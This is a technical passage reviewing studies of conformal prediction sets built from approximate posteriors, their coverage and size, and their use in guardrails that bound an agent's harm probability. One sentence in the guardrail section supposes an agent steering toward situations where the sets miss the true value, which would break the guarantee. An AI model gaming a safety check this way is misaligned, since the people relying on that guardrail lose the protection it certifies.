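The second size comparison uses PROVABGS, an astronomy simulator that turns a galaxy's physical parameters into a spectrum. Patel and colleagues used 11 parameters and a version of the simulator that gives the brightness at 1,400 wavelengths. Each approximate posterior was a mixture of 20 normal distributions. Before calibration, the nominal 95 per cent regions covered the true parameters 68 per cent of the time for the ELBO, 92 per cent for the IWBO and 95 per cent for FAVI. Calibration brought all three to about 95 per cent, and their estimated volumes were then infinite for the ELBO, 1.4 × 10⁹ for the IWBO and 5.4 × 10⁶ for FAVI. Patel and colleagues describe the ELBO and IWBO regions as statistically valid but too large to be informative.

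The IWBO result shows that good coverage before calibration does not ensure small sets. Its uncalibrated regions fell short of the target by less than 3 percentage points, about the same shortfall as FAVI's on the time series. Yet its calibrated sets had roughly 260 times the estimated volume of FAVI's on the same task. Part of this ratio reflects the number of parameters, because excess width multiplies across directions. A set that is 1.7 times too wide in each of 11 directions has about 340 times the volume.

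The volume is infinite because of the rounding effect mentioned earlier, in which the density at the threshold becomes zero. Single-precision arithmetic, the default in most neural-network software, rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. A normal density over 11 parameters falls to this fraction of its peak at a point 4.3 standard deviations from the centre in every parameter. In exact arithmetic the set would be finite, because the density of a normal mixture is positive everywhere but falls towards zero far from its centres. The infinite volume therefore shows that the ELBO posterior gave many true values almost no density, but not how large the set would have been with a more careful calculation.

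### How reliable the volumes are

For tasks with two parameters, Patel and colleagues measured a set's size by dividing the parameter space into a 200 by 200 grid and counting the cells inside the set. The galaxy task has 11 parameters, and an equally fine grid would have about 10²⁵ cells, so they used a random sample of parameter values instead. They estimated the volume by averaging over the whole sample, counting each value inside the set as one over its sampling density and each value outside as zero.

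This estimator works badly if the samples come only from an approximation q that is too narrow. The calibrated set then includes regions that q almost never samples, and the rare samples from those regions have very large weights. On the time series, sampling from q alone gave estimates of 51 for the ELBO, 70 for the IWBO and 19 for FAVI, although the parameter rectangle has an area of only 2. Patel and colleagues corrected this by drawing some samples from the prior, which is wider than the posterior, and averaging over ten mixing proportions. The estimates fell to 1.42, 1.52 and 0.84, which is 7 to 13 per cent above the grid values, with the three objectives in the same order.

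No grid was available to check the galaxy estimates in this way, and their standard errors are large (1.2 × 10⁹ for the IWBO and 3.3 × 10⁶ for FAVI). The ratio of 260 is therefore very uncertain, although sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Volumes also depend on the coordinates. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) gives an example with a standard normal parameter θ. The 95 per cent high-density interval for θ runs from −1.95 to 1.95, which corresponds to values of exp(θ) from 0.14 to 7.02. But the high-density interval computed directly for exp(θ) runs from 0.03 to 5.23. Changing the coordinates changes both the set and its measured size, so a volume of 5.4 × 10⁶ can't be interpreted without the units and the volume of values that were plausible before the observation.

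### Set size as training progresses

Another comparison uses training checkpoints, where the approximation improves while the network and task stay the same. Patel and colleagues saved a FAVI-trained network every 100 steps on four benchmark tasks, calibrated each version to 95 per cent coverage and measured the size of the sets for the first two parameters. They expected the sets to shrink as q approached the true posterior, and their plots of regions at several stages of training show this for every task they plotted, at every coverage level.

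The trend need not be monotonic. Patel and colleagues point out that the version that produces the smallest sets may come before the end of training, as the best version of a predictive model sometimes does.

They also tracked all three objectives on the ARCH task. FAVI tended to give the smallest sets, which they consider unsurprising because FAVI trains on simulated pairs from the same distribution used to measure size. Each measurement used only 20 simulated pairs, and they smoothed the curves, so the plots support a general ordering but not precise comparisons between neighbouring steps.

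### Local thresholds on benchmark tasks

The comparisons above use one threshold for all observations. Part of the extra size could come from this choice, since a posterior may rank parameters well at each observation but compare observations badly. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, tested two ways of adapting the threshold to the observation:

- LoCart fits a regression tree that predicts the conformity score from x. The tree divides the observations into groups with similar scores, and each group gets its own threshold.
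- The CDF method draws 1,000 parameters from the approximate posterior at x and replaces each candidate's score by the share of those draws that score no higher. A single threshold on this share then becomes a different density threshold at each observation.

Cabezas and colleagues tested the methods on ten standard tasks with 2 to 10 parameters, including epidemic and predator-prey models. For each task, they used 8,000 simulations to train the posterior and 2,000 to calibrate it, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. They could measure coverage at individual observations because samples from the true posterior are available for these tasks. With a posterior from a normalizing flow (a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complex one), the two local methods came closer to 90 per cent at individual observations than the alternatives on eight of the ten tasks. On the predator-prey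 model, the single threshold did better. LoCart also lost its advantage over the single threshold when the total budget was only 2,000 simulations, because each group had few calibration pairs.

Sets with more even coverage were not always smaller. Cabezas and colleagues report set areas for the three tasks that have two parameters. The table shows two of these tasks, with budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 simulations.

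| Task and budget | q's own 90% region | One threshold | LoCart | CDF method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, 10,000 | 8.14 | 9.85 | 9.92 | 9.89 |
| Gaussian mixture, 20,000 | 7.97 | 9.43 | 9.57 | 9.50 |
| Two Moons, 10,000 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| Two Moons, 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Calibration enlarged the sets on the Gaussian mixture, where the posterior was overconfident, and shrank them on Two Moons, where the posterior was too wide. On both tasks, LoCart's sets had almost the same area as those from a single threshold. On the third task, an epidemic model, LoCart's sets were 15 per cent smaller than those from a single threshold at the lower budget and 41 per cent smaller at the higher one, although the reported uncertainties are large. The CDF method's sets were larger than those from a single threshold at both budgets.

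Doubling the number of simulations reduced the area of the conformal sets built with a single threshold by 27 per cent on Two Moons, but by only 4 per cent on the Gaussian mixture. The larger budget also doubles the calibration data, but 2,000 calibration pairs are already enough to estimate a single threshold quite precisely, so nearly all of the reduction on Two Moons must come from a better posterior approximation.

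Cabezas and colleagues compare their regions with the exact ones in plots, but they measure closeness by coverage error rather than by a distance between regions. For Two Moons, the areas can be compared directly because the simulator has a simple formula. It places each observation on a thin half-ring whose position depends on θ. For most observations, the exact posterior consists of two half-rings of radius 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the distance from the centre. Its 90 per cent region is a strip about 0.033 wide and 0.31 long in each half-ring, and the two strips have a total area of about 0.021. The calibrated sets were 2.5 times this area with 10,000 simulations and 1.8 times with 20,000.

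Even so, these sets are informative. The prior for Two Moons covers an area of 4, so the larger sets rule out almost 99 per cent of it. A set can be more than twice as large as necessary and still be useful if the observation determines the parameters precisely.

Cabezas and colleagues also applied the methods to a model of brain activity with three parameters. For one observation, they plotted a region for each pair of parameters. The single threshold gave three large regions, while LoCart gave one large, one medium and one small. No exact posterior is available for this model, so the plots cannot show which sizes are right. In their conclusion, Cabezas and colleagues list the dependence on the initial posterior as a limitation of their method, since a poor approximation leads to wider sets even after local calibration.

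### A sweep of estimation bias

In the comparisons so far, several errors change at once when the training objective or the budget changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets*, instead vary the bias of a model directly. Their simulation has a standard normal input X and an outcome Y with mean (2X² + 1)/6 and noise variance 1/4. The model predicts

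μ̂(x; η) = [(η + 2)x² + 1 − η³]/6

so η = 0 gives the correct prediction and a larger η gives a more biased curve. The model is a regression predictor and not an approximate posterior, but its score, |y − μ̂(x)|, is affected by a wrong centre in the same way as in the Gaussian example.

The purpose of the simulation is to report only informative intervals, which in this case means intervals that contain no values at or below zero. A naive method builds ordinary conformal intervals at 90 per cent coverage and discards the uninformative ones. The formulas show what happens to it in the limit of a large calibration set:

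| | η = 0 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the conformal interval | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Coverage over all inputs | 90% | 90% |
| Share of intervals that are informative | 16% | 18% |
| Coverage among the informative intervals | 90% | 81% |

The bias makes every interval about 10 per cent wider, yet slightly more count as informative. At η = 1 the model overestimates the outcome when x is far from zero, which moves the intervals there upwards and away from zero. The intervals also miss the truth most often at those inputs. A worse model can therefore produce more informative sets, and the count alone is misleading unless coverage among those sets is also checked.

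Li and colleagues compare the naive method with three procedures that control the error rate among the reported intervals. Their own procedure constructs an informative interval for each input and gives it a trust score. For each interval, it counts the calibration examples that had a higher trust score but whose informative intervals missed the truth. The fewer such examples there are, the stronger the case for reporting the interval, and a standard correction for multiple tests sets the cut-off. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, all three procedures kept the error rate at or below 10 per cent for every η, but the naive method did not.

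These procedures remain valid when the model is biased, but they cannot recover lost information. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given way of constructing the intervals and a closely related error rate, ranking the intervals by their true probability of covering the outcome yields the largest number of correct reports. A biased model can at best match this ranking, and when it doesn't, the user has to accept fewer reports to keep the error rate at its limit.

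### Training the posterior to be conservative

Developers can train the posterior to be conservative instead of calibrating an overconfident one, so that its regions cover the truth at least as often as they should. Delaunoy argues for this on the ground that an overconfident posterior can lead researchers to reject a correct theory, whereas an underconfident one only leaves them unable to reject a wrong theory.

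Balancing, one of the methods in the thesis, adds a penalty to the training objective that discourages overconfident solutions. In Delaunoy's experiments, the resulting posteriors are often underconfident or close to calibrated.

Another method uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of the network's weights. Delaunoy chooses the distribution over weights so that, before training, the average output for every observation is approximately the prior over θ. Regions based on the prior are calibrated, since a 90 per cent region contains the true parameter 90 per cent of the time, but they are uninformative because they ignore the observation. Training moves the posterior away from the prior only as simulations accumulate.

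On four benchmark tasks, this method gave conservative or only slightly overconfident posteriors with as few as about ten simulations, while standard networks were overconfident. However, the Bayesian networks learned slowly, sometimes needing several orders of magnitude more simulations than a standard network to give the true parameter as much density. Reducing the influence of the initial distribution to one-hundredth sped up learning, but with few simulations the posterior then excluded some parameter values that well-trained posteriors keep. Each prediction also requires many network evaluations, 100 in these experiments.

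Conservative training therefore produces wide posteriors when there is little data, just as conformal calibration of a poor posterior produces wide sets. It also lacks a guarantee for a finite number of samples. Delaunoy notes that conformal prediction is the only method discussed in the thesis that has one. However, that guarantee applies only to regions, not to the whole posterior, whereas a conservative posterior can be used for other calculations, such as an average probability of harm.

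The evidence does not show which approach gives smaller sets at equal coverage. Delaunoy measures the density at the true parameter, which can rise because of a change of scale that calibration would have made anyway. Patel and colleagues included balanced methods in their coverage tests but did not compare set sizes, because the alternatives did not consistently reach the target coverage. Developers can combine the two approaches by calibrating a conservative posterior. If that posterior is too wide by the same factor everywhere, calibration may still leave the sets larger than necessary, as in the earlier example where tripling both standard deviations added 31 per cent.

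Conservative training is most attractive when simulations take a lot of computing time. Delaunoy tested it on simulations of the distribution of matter in the universe, of which 44,100 took more than 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. Calibration data are therefore limited too, since even the 200 simulations that Delaunoy held out for testing took about 160,000 processor hours. When data were scarce, the Bayesian network with the reduced initial influence was conservative where a single network was overconfident, and it also gave the true parameters more density, so better inference improved both reliability and informativeness.

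### When the simulator is wrong

All these studies draw their training, calibration and test data from the same simulator, so their coverage figures need not hold for real observations that come from a different process. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.9, if the real measuring instrument added a constant offset of 1 that the simulator left out, the coverage of the exact posterior's 90 per cent interval would fall to 34 per cent, but its width would not change.

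In the galaxy test, Patel and colleagues replaced PROVABGS with a faster neural network that imitates it and, for simplicity, added independent noise equal to 10 per cent of the signal at every wavelength. The calibrated regions contain the true parameters 95 per cent of the time for spectra generated under these assumptions, but real spectra may have different noise or features that the simulator lacks.

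The prior is also part of the simulator. Coverage is an average over parameters drawn from the prior, so it can be lower in an application where the true parameters are concentrated in a region where the network approximates the posterior poorly.

Delaunoy describes how sensitive neural posteriors can be to mismatches between simulator and reality. Other researchers have found small changes to an observation that drastically alter the approximate posterior, a worst case of such a mismatch. Comparing real observations with new data simulated from the fitted posterior can reveal some mismatches. Measuring the coverage and size of the sets in practice requires real observations whose true answers are known from another source. Delaunoy cites work that uses a limited number of these, obtained by a more costly procedure, to correct the approximate posterior.

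## Comparisons on measured data and trained networks

Nobody knows the distribution that generates patient records or photographs, so researchers cannot compute the smallest possible sets for them. They can still calibrate two models to the same coverage on the same data and compare their set sizes. As in the simulations, a difference larger than the sampling error must come from the models or the scores.

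### Wrong priors on patient data

Statisticians had proposed conformal versions of Bayesian models by 2001, but only for models whose posterior has a simple formula. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, extended the idea to any model for which MCMC can supply posterior draws. Their method needs no separate calibration set. For each candidate outcome y at a new input x, it works as follows:

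1. Add the pair (x, y) to the n training examples and update the posterior. Instead of running MCMC again, reuse the existing draws of θ and weight each one by the likelihood f(y | x, θ).
2. Compute the posterior predictive density of all n + 1 examples under the updated posterior.
3. Keep y if more than a fraction α of these densities are no higher than its own.

In one test, Fong and Holmes predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements, with the outcome scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They aimed for 80 per cent coverage and averaged the results over 50 random divisions of the data. They ran the model with reasonable priors and with two bad ones. One bad prior strongly favours very small noise. The other pushes all regression coefficients towards zero, so the measurements have little effect on the predictions.

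| Prior | Coverage (Bayesian) | Length (Bayesian) | Coverage (conformal) | Length (conformal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable noise | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Noise too small | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |
| Reasonable coefficients | 80.5% | 1.85 | 80.9% | 1.86 |
| Coefficients near zero | 77.9% | 2.56 | 80.9% | 2.60 |

The noise prior makes the Bayesian intervals far too short but leaves their centres almost unchanged, and calibration removes this error completely. The coefficient prior moves the centres, which is an ordering error, and the conformal intervals become 40 per cent longer. Their length of 2.60 is close to the 2.56 needed for a normal outcome with standard deviation 1 if the model had no measurements.

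Coverage before calibration gave little indication of this. With the coefficients near zero, the model's noise estimate rose from 0.71 to 1, so its uncalibrated intervals still covered 78 per cent of outcomes. Coverage fell by less than 3 percentage points under the prior that did lasting damage, but by 24 under the harmless one.

Conformal calibration can also shorten intervals on measured data. For house prices in Boston, a model with normal errors overestimated the typical spread, probably because a few prices lie very far from the prediction. Its intervals covered 86 per cent of outcomes instead of the intended 80 per cent, and calibration shortened them by 17 per cent.

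Fong and Holmes also used a dataset of 919 radon measurements from Minnesota homes, divided among 85 counties. They calibrated each county separately, which often left fewer than the minimum number of calibration examples. About half of the counties have four measurements or fewer. With four measurements, the conformal set is the whole real line for any coverage target above 80 per cent.

These results all concern wrong models, not poor posterior approximations. Fong and Holmes used MCMC, so their posteriors are close to exact for the model and prior they chose. They mention that, with a correction, the weighting step might work for variational posteriors, but they did not test this.

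### A missing variable

A model can also lack an input that affects the outcome. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this case together with bad priors. Their data are simulated, but the design is similar in that they kept the calibration step fixed and changed the model. They fitted a linear regression with 20 coefficients to only 30 examples and used another 30 to calibrate the intervals to 90 per cent coverage. The calibration, which closely resembles split conformal prediction, widens the central interval of the predictive distribution until at most 10 per cent of the calibration outcomes fall outside.

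The true coefficients were close to zero, and Melev and Kauermann moved the centre of the prior from −10 to 10. The uncalibrated intervals kept the same width, because in a linear model with known noise the width does not depend on where the prior is centred. Their coverage fell to about 50 per cent for the most distant priors. The calibrated intervals widened as the prior moved away from the true values, and kept their coverage for centres between −5 and 5.

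Melev and Kauermann then generated outcomes with an additional variable that was not given to the model. When its coefficient was 1, calibration again restored the coverage by widening the intervals. When the coefficient was 3, even the calibrated intervals fell short of 90 per cent. This numerical failure occurred because Melev and Kauermann estimated the predictive distribution from samples, and an interval can't extend beyond the most extreme sample. With a poor model, the required tail probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴⁰.

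Even perfect inference would leave some of the extra width in this experiment. The noise variance is 4, and the missing variable adds the square of its coefficient to that. With unlimited data, the shortest 90 per cent interval would be 6.6 wide if the model could use the variable. Without the variable, it would be 7.4 wide for a coefficient of 1 and 11.9 for a coefficient of 3. To remove this extra width, a developer would need to measure the missing variable, because a more accurate posterior over the other coefficients cannot make up for its absence.

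### Two kinds of uninformative label set

When there are only two possible labels, a set is uninformative if it contains both or neither. Fong and Holmes counted both kinds of set for 569 breast tumours (malignant or benign) and 195 voice recordings (from people with or without Parkinson's disease). The Bayesian sets are the smallest that hold at least 80 per cent of the predicted probability, and the conformal sets have a coverage target of 80 per cent.

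| | Tumours, Bayesian | Tumours, conformal | Voices, Bayesian | Voices, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.0% | 81.2% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Sets with both labels | 5.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty sets | 0% | 18.6% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Errors among single-label sets | 1.1% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 12.4% |

On the tumour data, the model is right far more often than the target requires. Conformal calibration brings coverage down to 80 per cent by setting a threshold so strict that in doubtful cases neither label passes. The sets hold 0.81 labels on average, against 1.06 for the Bayesian sets, but nearly one patient in five gets an empty set. On the voice recordings, calibration replaces most of the two-label sets with a single label, and the error rate among single-label sets almost doubles. Average size is therefore misleading as a measure of efficiency when the target is below the model's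 accuracy, unless the researcher also reports how many sets are empty.

### Five approximations to a network's posterior

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over all plausible settings of its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction and Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared five ways to approximate this average:

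- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary training method, finds one good setting of the weights.
- A deep ensemble averages the predictions of five networks trained from different starting points.
- Mean-field variational inference maximizes the ELBO with a separate distribution for each weight.
- Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), a relative of MCMC, collects about 1,000 settings of the weights during a very long training run.
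- The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around an SGD solution, in this case only for the last layer.

Scemama and Kapusta applied split conformal prediction to each, with 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 500 from a set of CT scans showing 11 organs. They did not use the Laplace approximation on the scans. The score is one minus the predicted probability. The table gives the average number of labels per set.

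| | SGD | Ensemble | Mean-field | SGHMC | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 95%: coverage before calibration | 88% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Photographs, 95%: size before calibration | 1.38 | 1.76 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 4.96 |
| Photographs, 95%: conformal size | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| Photographs, 99%: conformal size | 4.10 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 4.41 |
| Scans, 95%: conformal size | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.15 | – |
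| Scans, 99%: conformal size | 3.46 | 3.02 | 2.94 | 1.88 | – |

At 95 per cent, the largest sets for the photographs were 3.6 times the size of the smallest before calibration, but only 1.2 times after it. Most of the difference between the methods was therefore in how confident they were rather than in how they ranked the labels. The remaining gap is far smaller than the 260-fold ratio of volumes in the galaxy simulation, although a count of labels and a volume in 11 dimensions are hardly comparable.

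The gaps are wider at 99 per cent. On the scans, SGD's sets were 84 per cent larger than SGHMC's. This figure is less certain than the others. With 500 calibration images, the 99 per cent threshold is the fifth-largest score, so a few unusual scans can change it a lot. Scemama and Kapusta also ran SGHMC only once because it takes a lot of computation, and they measured all the sizes in the table on the calibration images themselves.

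The uncalibrated sets from mean-field inference covered 99 per cent of the labels here when the target was 95, so the method was not overconfident. Yet it maximizes the same kind of objective that gave narrow posteriors in the simulations. A distribution that is too narrow over the weights can evidently still give cautious predictions about labels.

The larger uncalibrated sets had higher coverage when Scemama and Kapusta tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs, where the conformal guarantee no longer applied. Calibration had removed about one label from the average SGHMC set, and it lowered coverage on the corrupted images by about 20 percentage points. Some of the labels that calibration removes as unnecessary can therefore be useful after the data change.

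### Spacecraft orientation from images

Spacecraft navigation provides an unusually clear case of valid but useless sets. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a network to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from synthetic images. The network's backbone, which other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs, turns an image into a list of features, and a small head turns those features into a position and an orientation.

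The conformity score for orientation is the angle of the rotation between a candidate and the network's estimate. The conformal set contains every orientation within a threshold angle a of the estimate, which Dolgov calls an attitude cone with half-angle a. If a is in radians, the cone contains a fraction (a − sin a)/π of all possible orientations. Dolgov calibrated the cones to 90 per cent coverage on 1,000 synthetic images and tested them on another 1,000.

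When Dolgov froze the backbone and trained only the head, the cones had half-angles between 2.16 and 2.42 radians (124 to 139 degrees) and contained 42 to 56 per cent of all orientations. Their coverage on synthetic images was between 89 and 91 per cent, so they were valid, but no navigation system could use them. Training the last stage of the backbone as well reduced the half-angles to between 0.46 and 0.58 radians, and the cones then contained at most about 1 per cent of all orientations.

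Both ranges include versions of the network trained on randomly altered images. The following table omits them and adds two other versions of the head. Each range covers three training runs.

| What was trained | Mean rotation error (radians) | Half-angle (radians) | Share of all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, 4,000 images, 1,000 features | 1.65 | 2.81–2.86 | 79–82% |
| Head, 28,000 images, 2,048 features | 1.03 | 2.16–2.35 | 42–52% |
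| The same head after tuning | 0.93 | 2.15–2.31 | 42–50% |
| Head and last stage, 28,000 images | 0.32 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.5–0.8% |

If every orientation were equally likely, a fixed guess that ignored the image would need a cone holding 90 per cent of them, so the first version was barely better than guessing. Tuning the second version's head reduced the mean error by a tenth but hardly changed the cone. The threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the errors, so improving typical cases doesn't lower it if the large errors remain.

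Training the last stage cut the mean error from 1.03 to 0.32 radians and removed most of the large errors. This is likely because a backbone trained to recognise kinds of objects can discard much of the information about their orientation, and the head cannot recover what the features have lost. Dolgov also tested whether adjusting the backbone's normalisation, the step that rescales its internal signals, to the new images could alone explain the gain. Doing this without retraining the weights made the cones wider, at 2.64 to 2.67 radians.

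On real images of a spacecraft model, the coverage of the narrow cones fell to between 9 and 38 per cent. This is a failure of validity, which is a different problem from large sets.

### The same network with different scores

Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, measured how much the choice of score alone affects set size on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Boman applied 19 versions of the score to one ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with 76 per cent accuracy, using 40,000 images for calibration and 10,000 for testing. Averaged over error rates from 0.1 per cent to the network's own error rate of 24 per cent, the mean set size ranged from 7.6 labels for the best score to 166 for the worst.

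The worst score is a margin, the highest probability among the other labels minus the candidate label's probability. When Boman computed the margin from the network's raw outputs, before they were converted into probabilities, the average set shrank from 166 labels to 8.8. Both versions rank the labels of any single image in the same order, so the difference comes entirely from how scores compare between images.

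This happens because a margin between probabilities cannot exceed the probability of the most likely label. If the calibrated threshold is 0.7 and the network gives its most likely label for an image a probability of 0.6, every margin for that image is at most 0.6 and all 1,000 labels enter the set. Every image whose top probability is below 0.7 therefore gets a vacuous set. Margins between raw outputs have no such ceiling, so very unlikely labels keep high scores and stay out of the set.

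The choice of score can also change which network appears better. The table shows Boman's size measure for four networks and three scores. The first score compares the predicted probabilities with a perfect prediction of the candidate label. The second compares them with the average prediction for images of that label. The third adds up the probabilities from the largest down to the candidate's.

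| Network (accuracy) | Distance to perfect prediction | Distance to class average | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (69.8%) | 10.6 | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| ResNet-50 (76.2%) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (77.7%) | 10.7 | 7.4 | 26.2 |
| ViT-B16 (81.1%) | 8.9 | 6.9 | 25.8 |

More accurate networks give smaller sets with the class-average score, but with cumulative probability the most accurate network gives sets 66 per cent larger than those of ResNet-50. The comparison is not quite fair to the accurate networks, because the measure averages only over target error rates up to each network's own error rate. That limit is 30 per cent for ResNet-18 and 19 per cent for ViT-B16, and stricter targets require larger sets.

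The same sensitivity appears in Scemama and Kapusta's results. On the scans at 95 per cent, mean-field inference gave smaller sets than SGD with the score in the table above (1.18 labels against 1.33) but larger sets with a cumulative score (1.95 against 1.59). So a large set is weak evidence of a poor posterior until the developer has tried other scores, which takes far less computation than running inference again.

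Boman also tested separate thresholds for each label when some labels are rare. In a version of CIFAR100, a dataset with 100 classes, ten classes each made up about 0.1 per cent of the images and had about ten calibration examples. At 90 per cent coverage, each rare label appeared in 7 to 28 per cent of the sets, depending on the score. Separate thresholds protect rare cases, but with so few examples they do so by adding the rare labels to many sets where they do not belong.

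### Accuracy, model size and posterior quality

These experiments show that changing a trained model can greatly alter the size of valid sets, but they don't show how much of the change is due to a better posterior. Dolgov's network outputs a single estimate rather than a posterior, and training its last stage increased both its accuracy and the number of trained weights. Scemama and Kapusta's ensemble contains five networks instead of one, and SGHMC averages about a thousand settings of the weights. Averaging often improves accuracy even if it doesn't bring the prediction closer to the true posterior average. Scemama and Kapusta's methods differed in accuracy, and they had no exact posterior to compare any of the methods with.

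Comparing the Laplace approximation with SGD comes closest to a controlled test, because the approximation starts from a network trained with SGD and changes only how uncertainty in the last layer is treated. Its uncalibrated sets for the photographs were 3.6 times the size of SGD's at 95 per cent. After calibration, they were 3 per cent smaller than SGD's at 95 per cent coverage and 8 per cent larger at 99 per cent. Part of these small differences may come from the choice of starting network, since Scemama and Kapusta trained five networks with SGD and built the Laplace approximation on one of them.

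Fong and Holmes isolated a cause by changing only the prior, but that cause was an error in the model. To isolate the effect of approximate inference on a trained network, researchers would need several approximations with equal accuracy and a reference posterior for the same network, as the simulation benchmarks have.

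## Guardrail tests: when a harm bound rejects nearly every action

A guardrail permits an action only if the most dangerous value in the conformal set still gives an acceptable probability of harm. Widening the set by the same amount can therefore block almost every action in one application and none in another, depending on where the dangerous values lie.

### From a conformal set to a bound on average harm

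Let h be the true harm probability of a proposed action and B the harm bound from its conformal set. B can be lower than h only if the set misses the true θ. In that case h could be as high as 1, but this happens in at most a fraction α of cases. Averaging over all cases gives

average of h ≤ average of B + α

The same argument applies to a guardrail that blocks every action with B above a limit c. If π is the share of proposed actions that it permits, then

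P(the action is permitted and causes harm) ≤ cπ + α

The α in this bound is pessimistic because it treats every miss as a permitted action that certainly causes harm. But we cannot drop it without further assumptions, so a guardrail that uses sets with 90 per cent coverage cannot certify a risk below 10 per cent, however strict the limit c. To certify a risk of at most 1 per cent, a developer could set both c and α to 0.5 per cent.

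A smaller α means larger sets. With normally distributed errors, lowering α from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent doubles the width of the interval.

Harm is harder to bound when an agent makes repeated decisions. If it acts 25 times and each conformal set has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the true value, the chance of at least one miss is 93 per cent. To control the risk over a whole task, the developer has to use a much smaller α at each step or calibrate on whole tasks.

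The bound holds whichever action the agent picks, because the action does not affect whether the set contains θ. But it can fail if the agent steers towards situations where the sets miss θ more often, because the calibration examples then no longer represent the guardrail's inputs.

### Permission rates in the Gaussian example

The Gaussian example from Patel and colleagues shows how posterior error affects the share of permitted actions. Suppose that an action causes harm exactly when θ is above 1, which is true in 16 per cent of cases. The guardrail permits the action only when the whole conformal interval, tx ± z√κ, lies below 1. For a slope t other than zero, the share of permitted cases is

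π = Φ((1 − z√κ) / |t|)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With ρ = 0.9 and a large calibration set, the shares are as follows.

| Slope t | 90% coverage | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (exact posterior) | 62% | 45% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (data ignored) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.9 (wrong sign) | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Although 84 per cent of the actions are harmless, the guardrail permits only 62 per cent of them at 90 per cent coverage and half as many at 99.9 per cent, even with the exact posterior. Better inference cannot prevent these rejections of harmless actions, because they come from real uncertainty about θ and from the strict target.

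A poor posterior matters more as the coverage target becomes stricter. With slope 0.5, the interval is 36 per cent wider than the exact posterior's at every coverage level. At 90 per cent coverage, this extra width reduces the permitted share by 10 percentage points. At 99.9 per cent, it removes nine-tenths of the permissions the exact posterior would give. A posterior that seems adequate in tests at 90 per cent coverage can therefore be useless in a guardrail that has to certify a small risk.

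Part of the loss comes from the score, which makes the interval extend equally far in both directions even though only high values of θ are dangerous. If the developer uses the score θ − tx instead, the set has an upper limit but no lower one, and all of the permitted misses fall on the dangerous side. At 90 per cent coverage, the guardrail then permits 69 per cent of cases with a slope of 0.9 or 0.5, and 39 per cent with a slope of 0.2. With the symmetric interval, it permitted 4 per cent at a slope of 0.2.

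This easy repair works less well at stricter targets. At 99.9 per cent coverage, the one-sided set raises the share of actions permitted from 31 to 35 per cent with the exact posterior and from 3 to 5 per cent with slope 0.5. A large gap between the two posteriors remains, so a developer who needs this level of coverage has a much stronger reason to improve the inference.

### Wide sets that block nothing

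Now suppose that harm begins at θ = 2 instead of 1. With slope 0, the 90 per cent interval is ±1.645 for every observation, so it never reaches the harmful region and the guardrail permits every case. With the exact posterior, the guardrail permits only 92 per cent of cases, because the intervals move with the observation and sometimes extend above 2.

The uninformative guardrail satisfies the guarantee even though it lets through every harmful case, because these make up only 2.3 per cent of all cases, well within the 10 per cent that the coverage level allows. The developer would notice the problem only after raising the coverage target. Once the target passes 95.4 per cent, the interval extends beyond 2, and the guardrail that had permitted every case rejects them all. With the exact posterior, the guardrail still permits 84 per cent of cases at 99 per cent coverage.

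Conformal safety systems are not always overcautious in practice. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), a survey, describes a driver-alert system and a warning system for robotic grasping. Their guarantees held in experiments, and fewer than 1 per cent of their alerts were false positives.

### Risk among the permitted actions

The bound on harm is an average over all proposed actions, including those that the guardrail blocks. A user will often care more about the actions that go ahead. Dividing the earlier bound by the permitted share gives

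P(harm, given permission) ≤ c + α/π

When the guardrail permits few actions, this bound can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative. For example, at 90 per cent coverage with a slope of 0.2, α is 10 per cent and π is 4 per cent.

The actual risk among the permitted actions can be much lower or much higher than α. With the exact posterior and 90 per cent coverage, about 0.6 per cent of the permitted actions in the Gaussian example cause harm, because the guardrail permits an action only when the observation is low, and a high θ is then rare.

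With slope −0.9, the guardrail permits about 1 per cent of cases, and more than 99 per cent of those are harmful. The posterior's slope has the wrong sign, so it places θ far below zero only when the observation and the true θ are both very high. The marginal guarantee still holds because these cases are rare. A low permission rate is therefore not evidence that the permitted actions are safe, and a developer has to measure harm among them separately.

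### The exploding bandit

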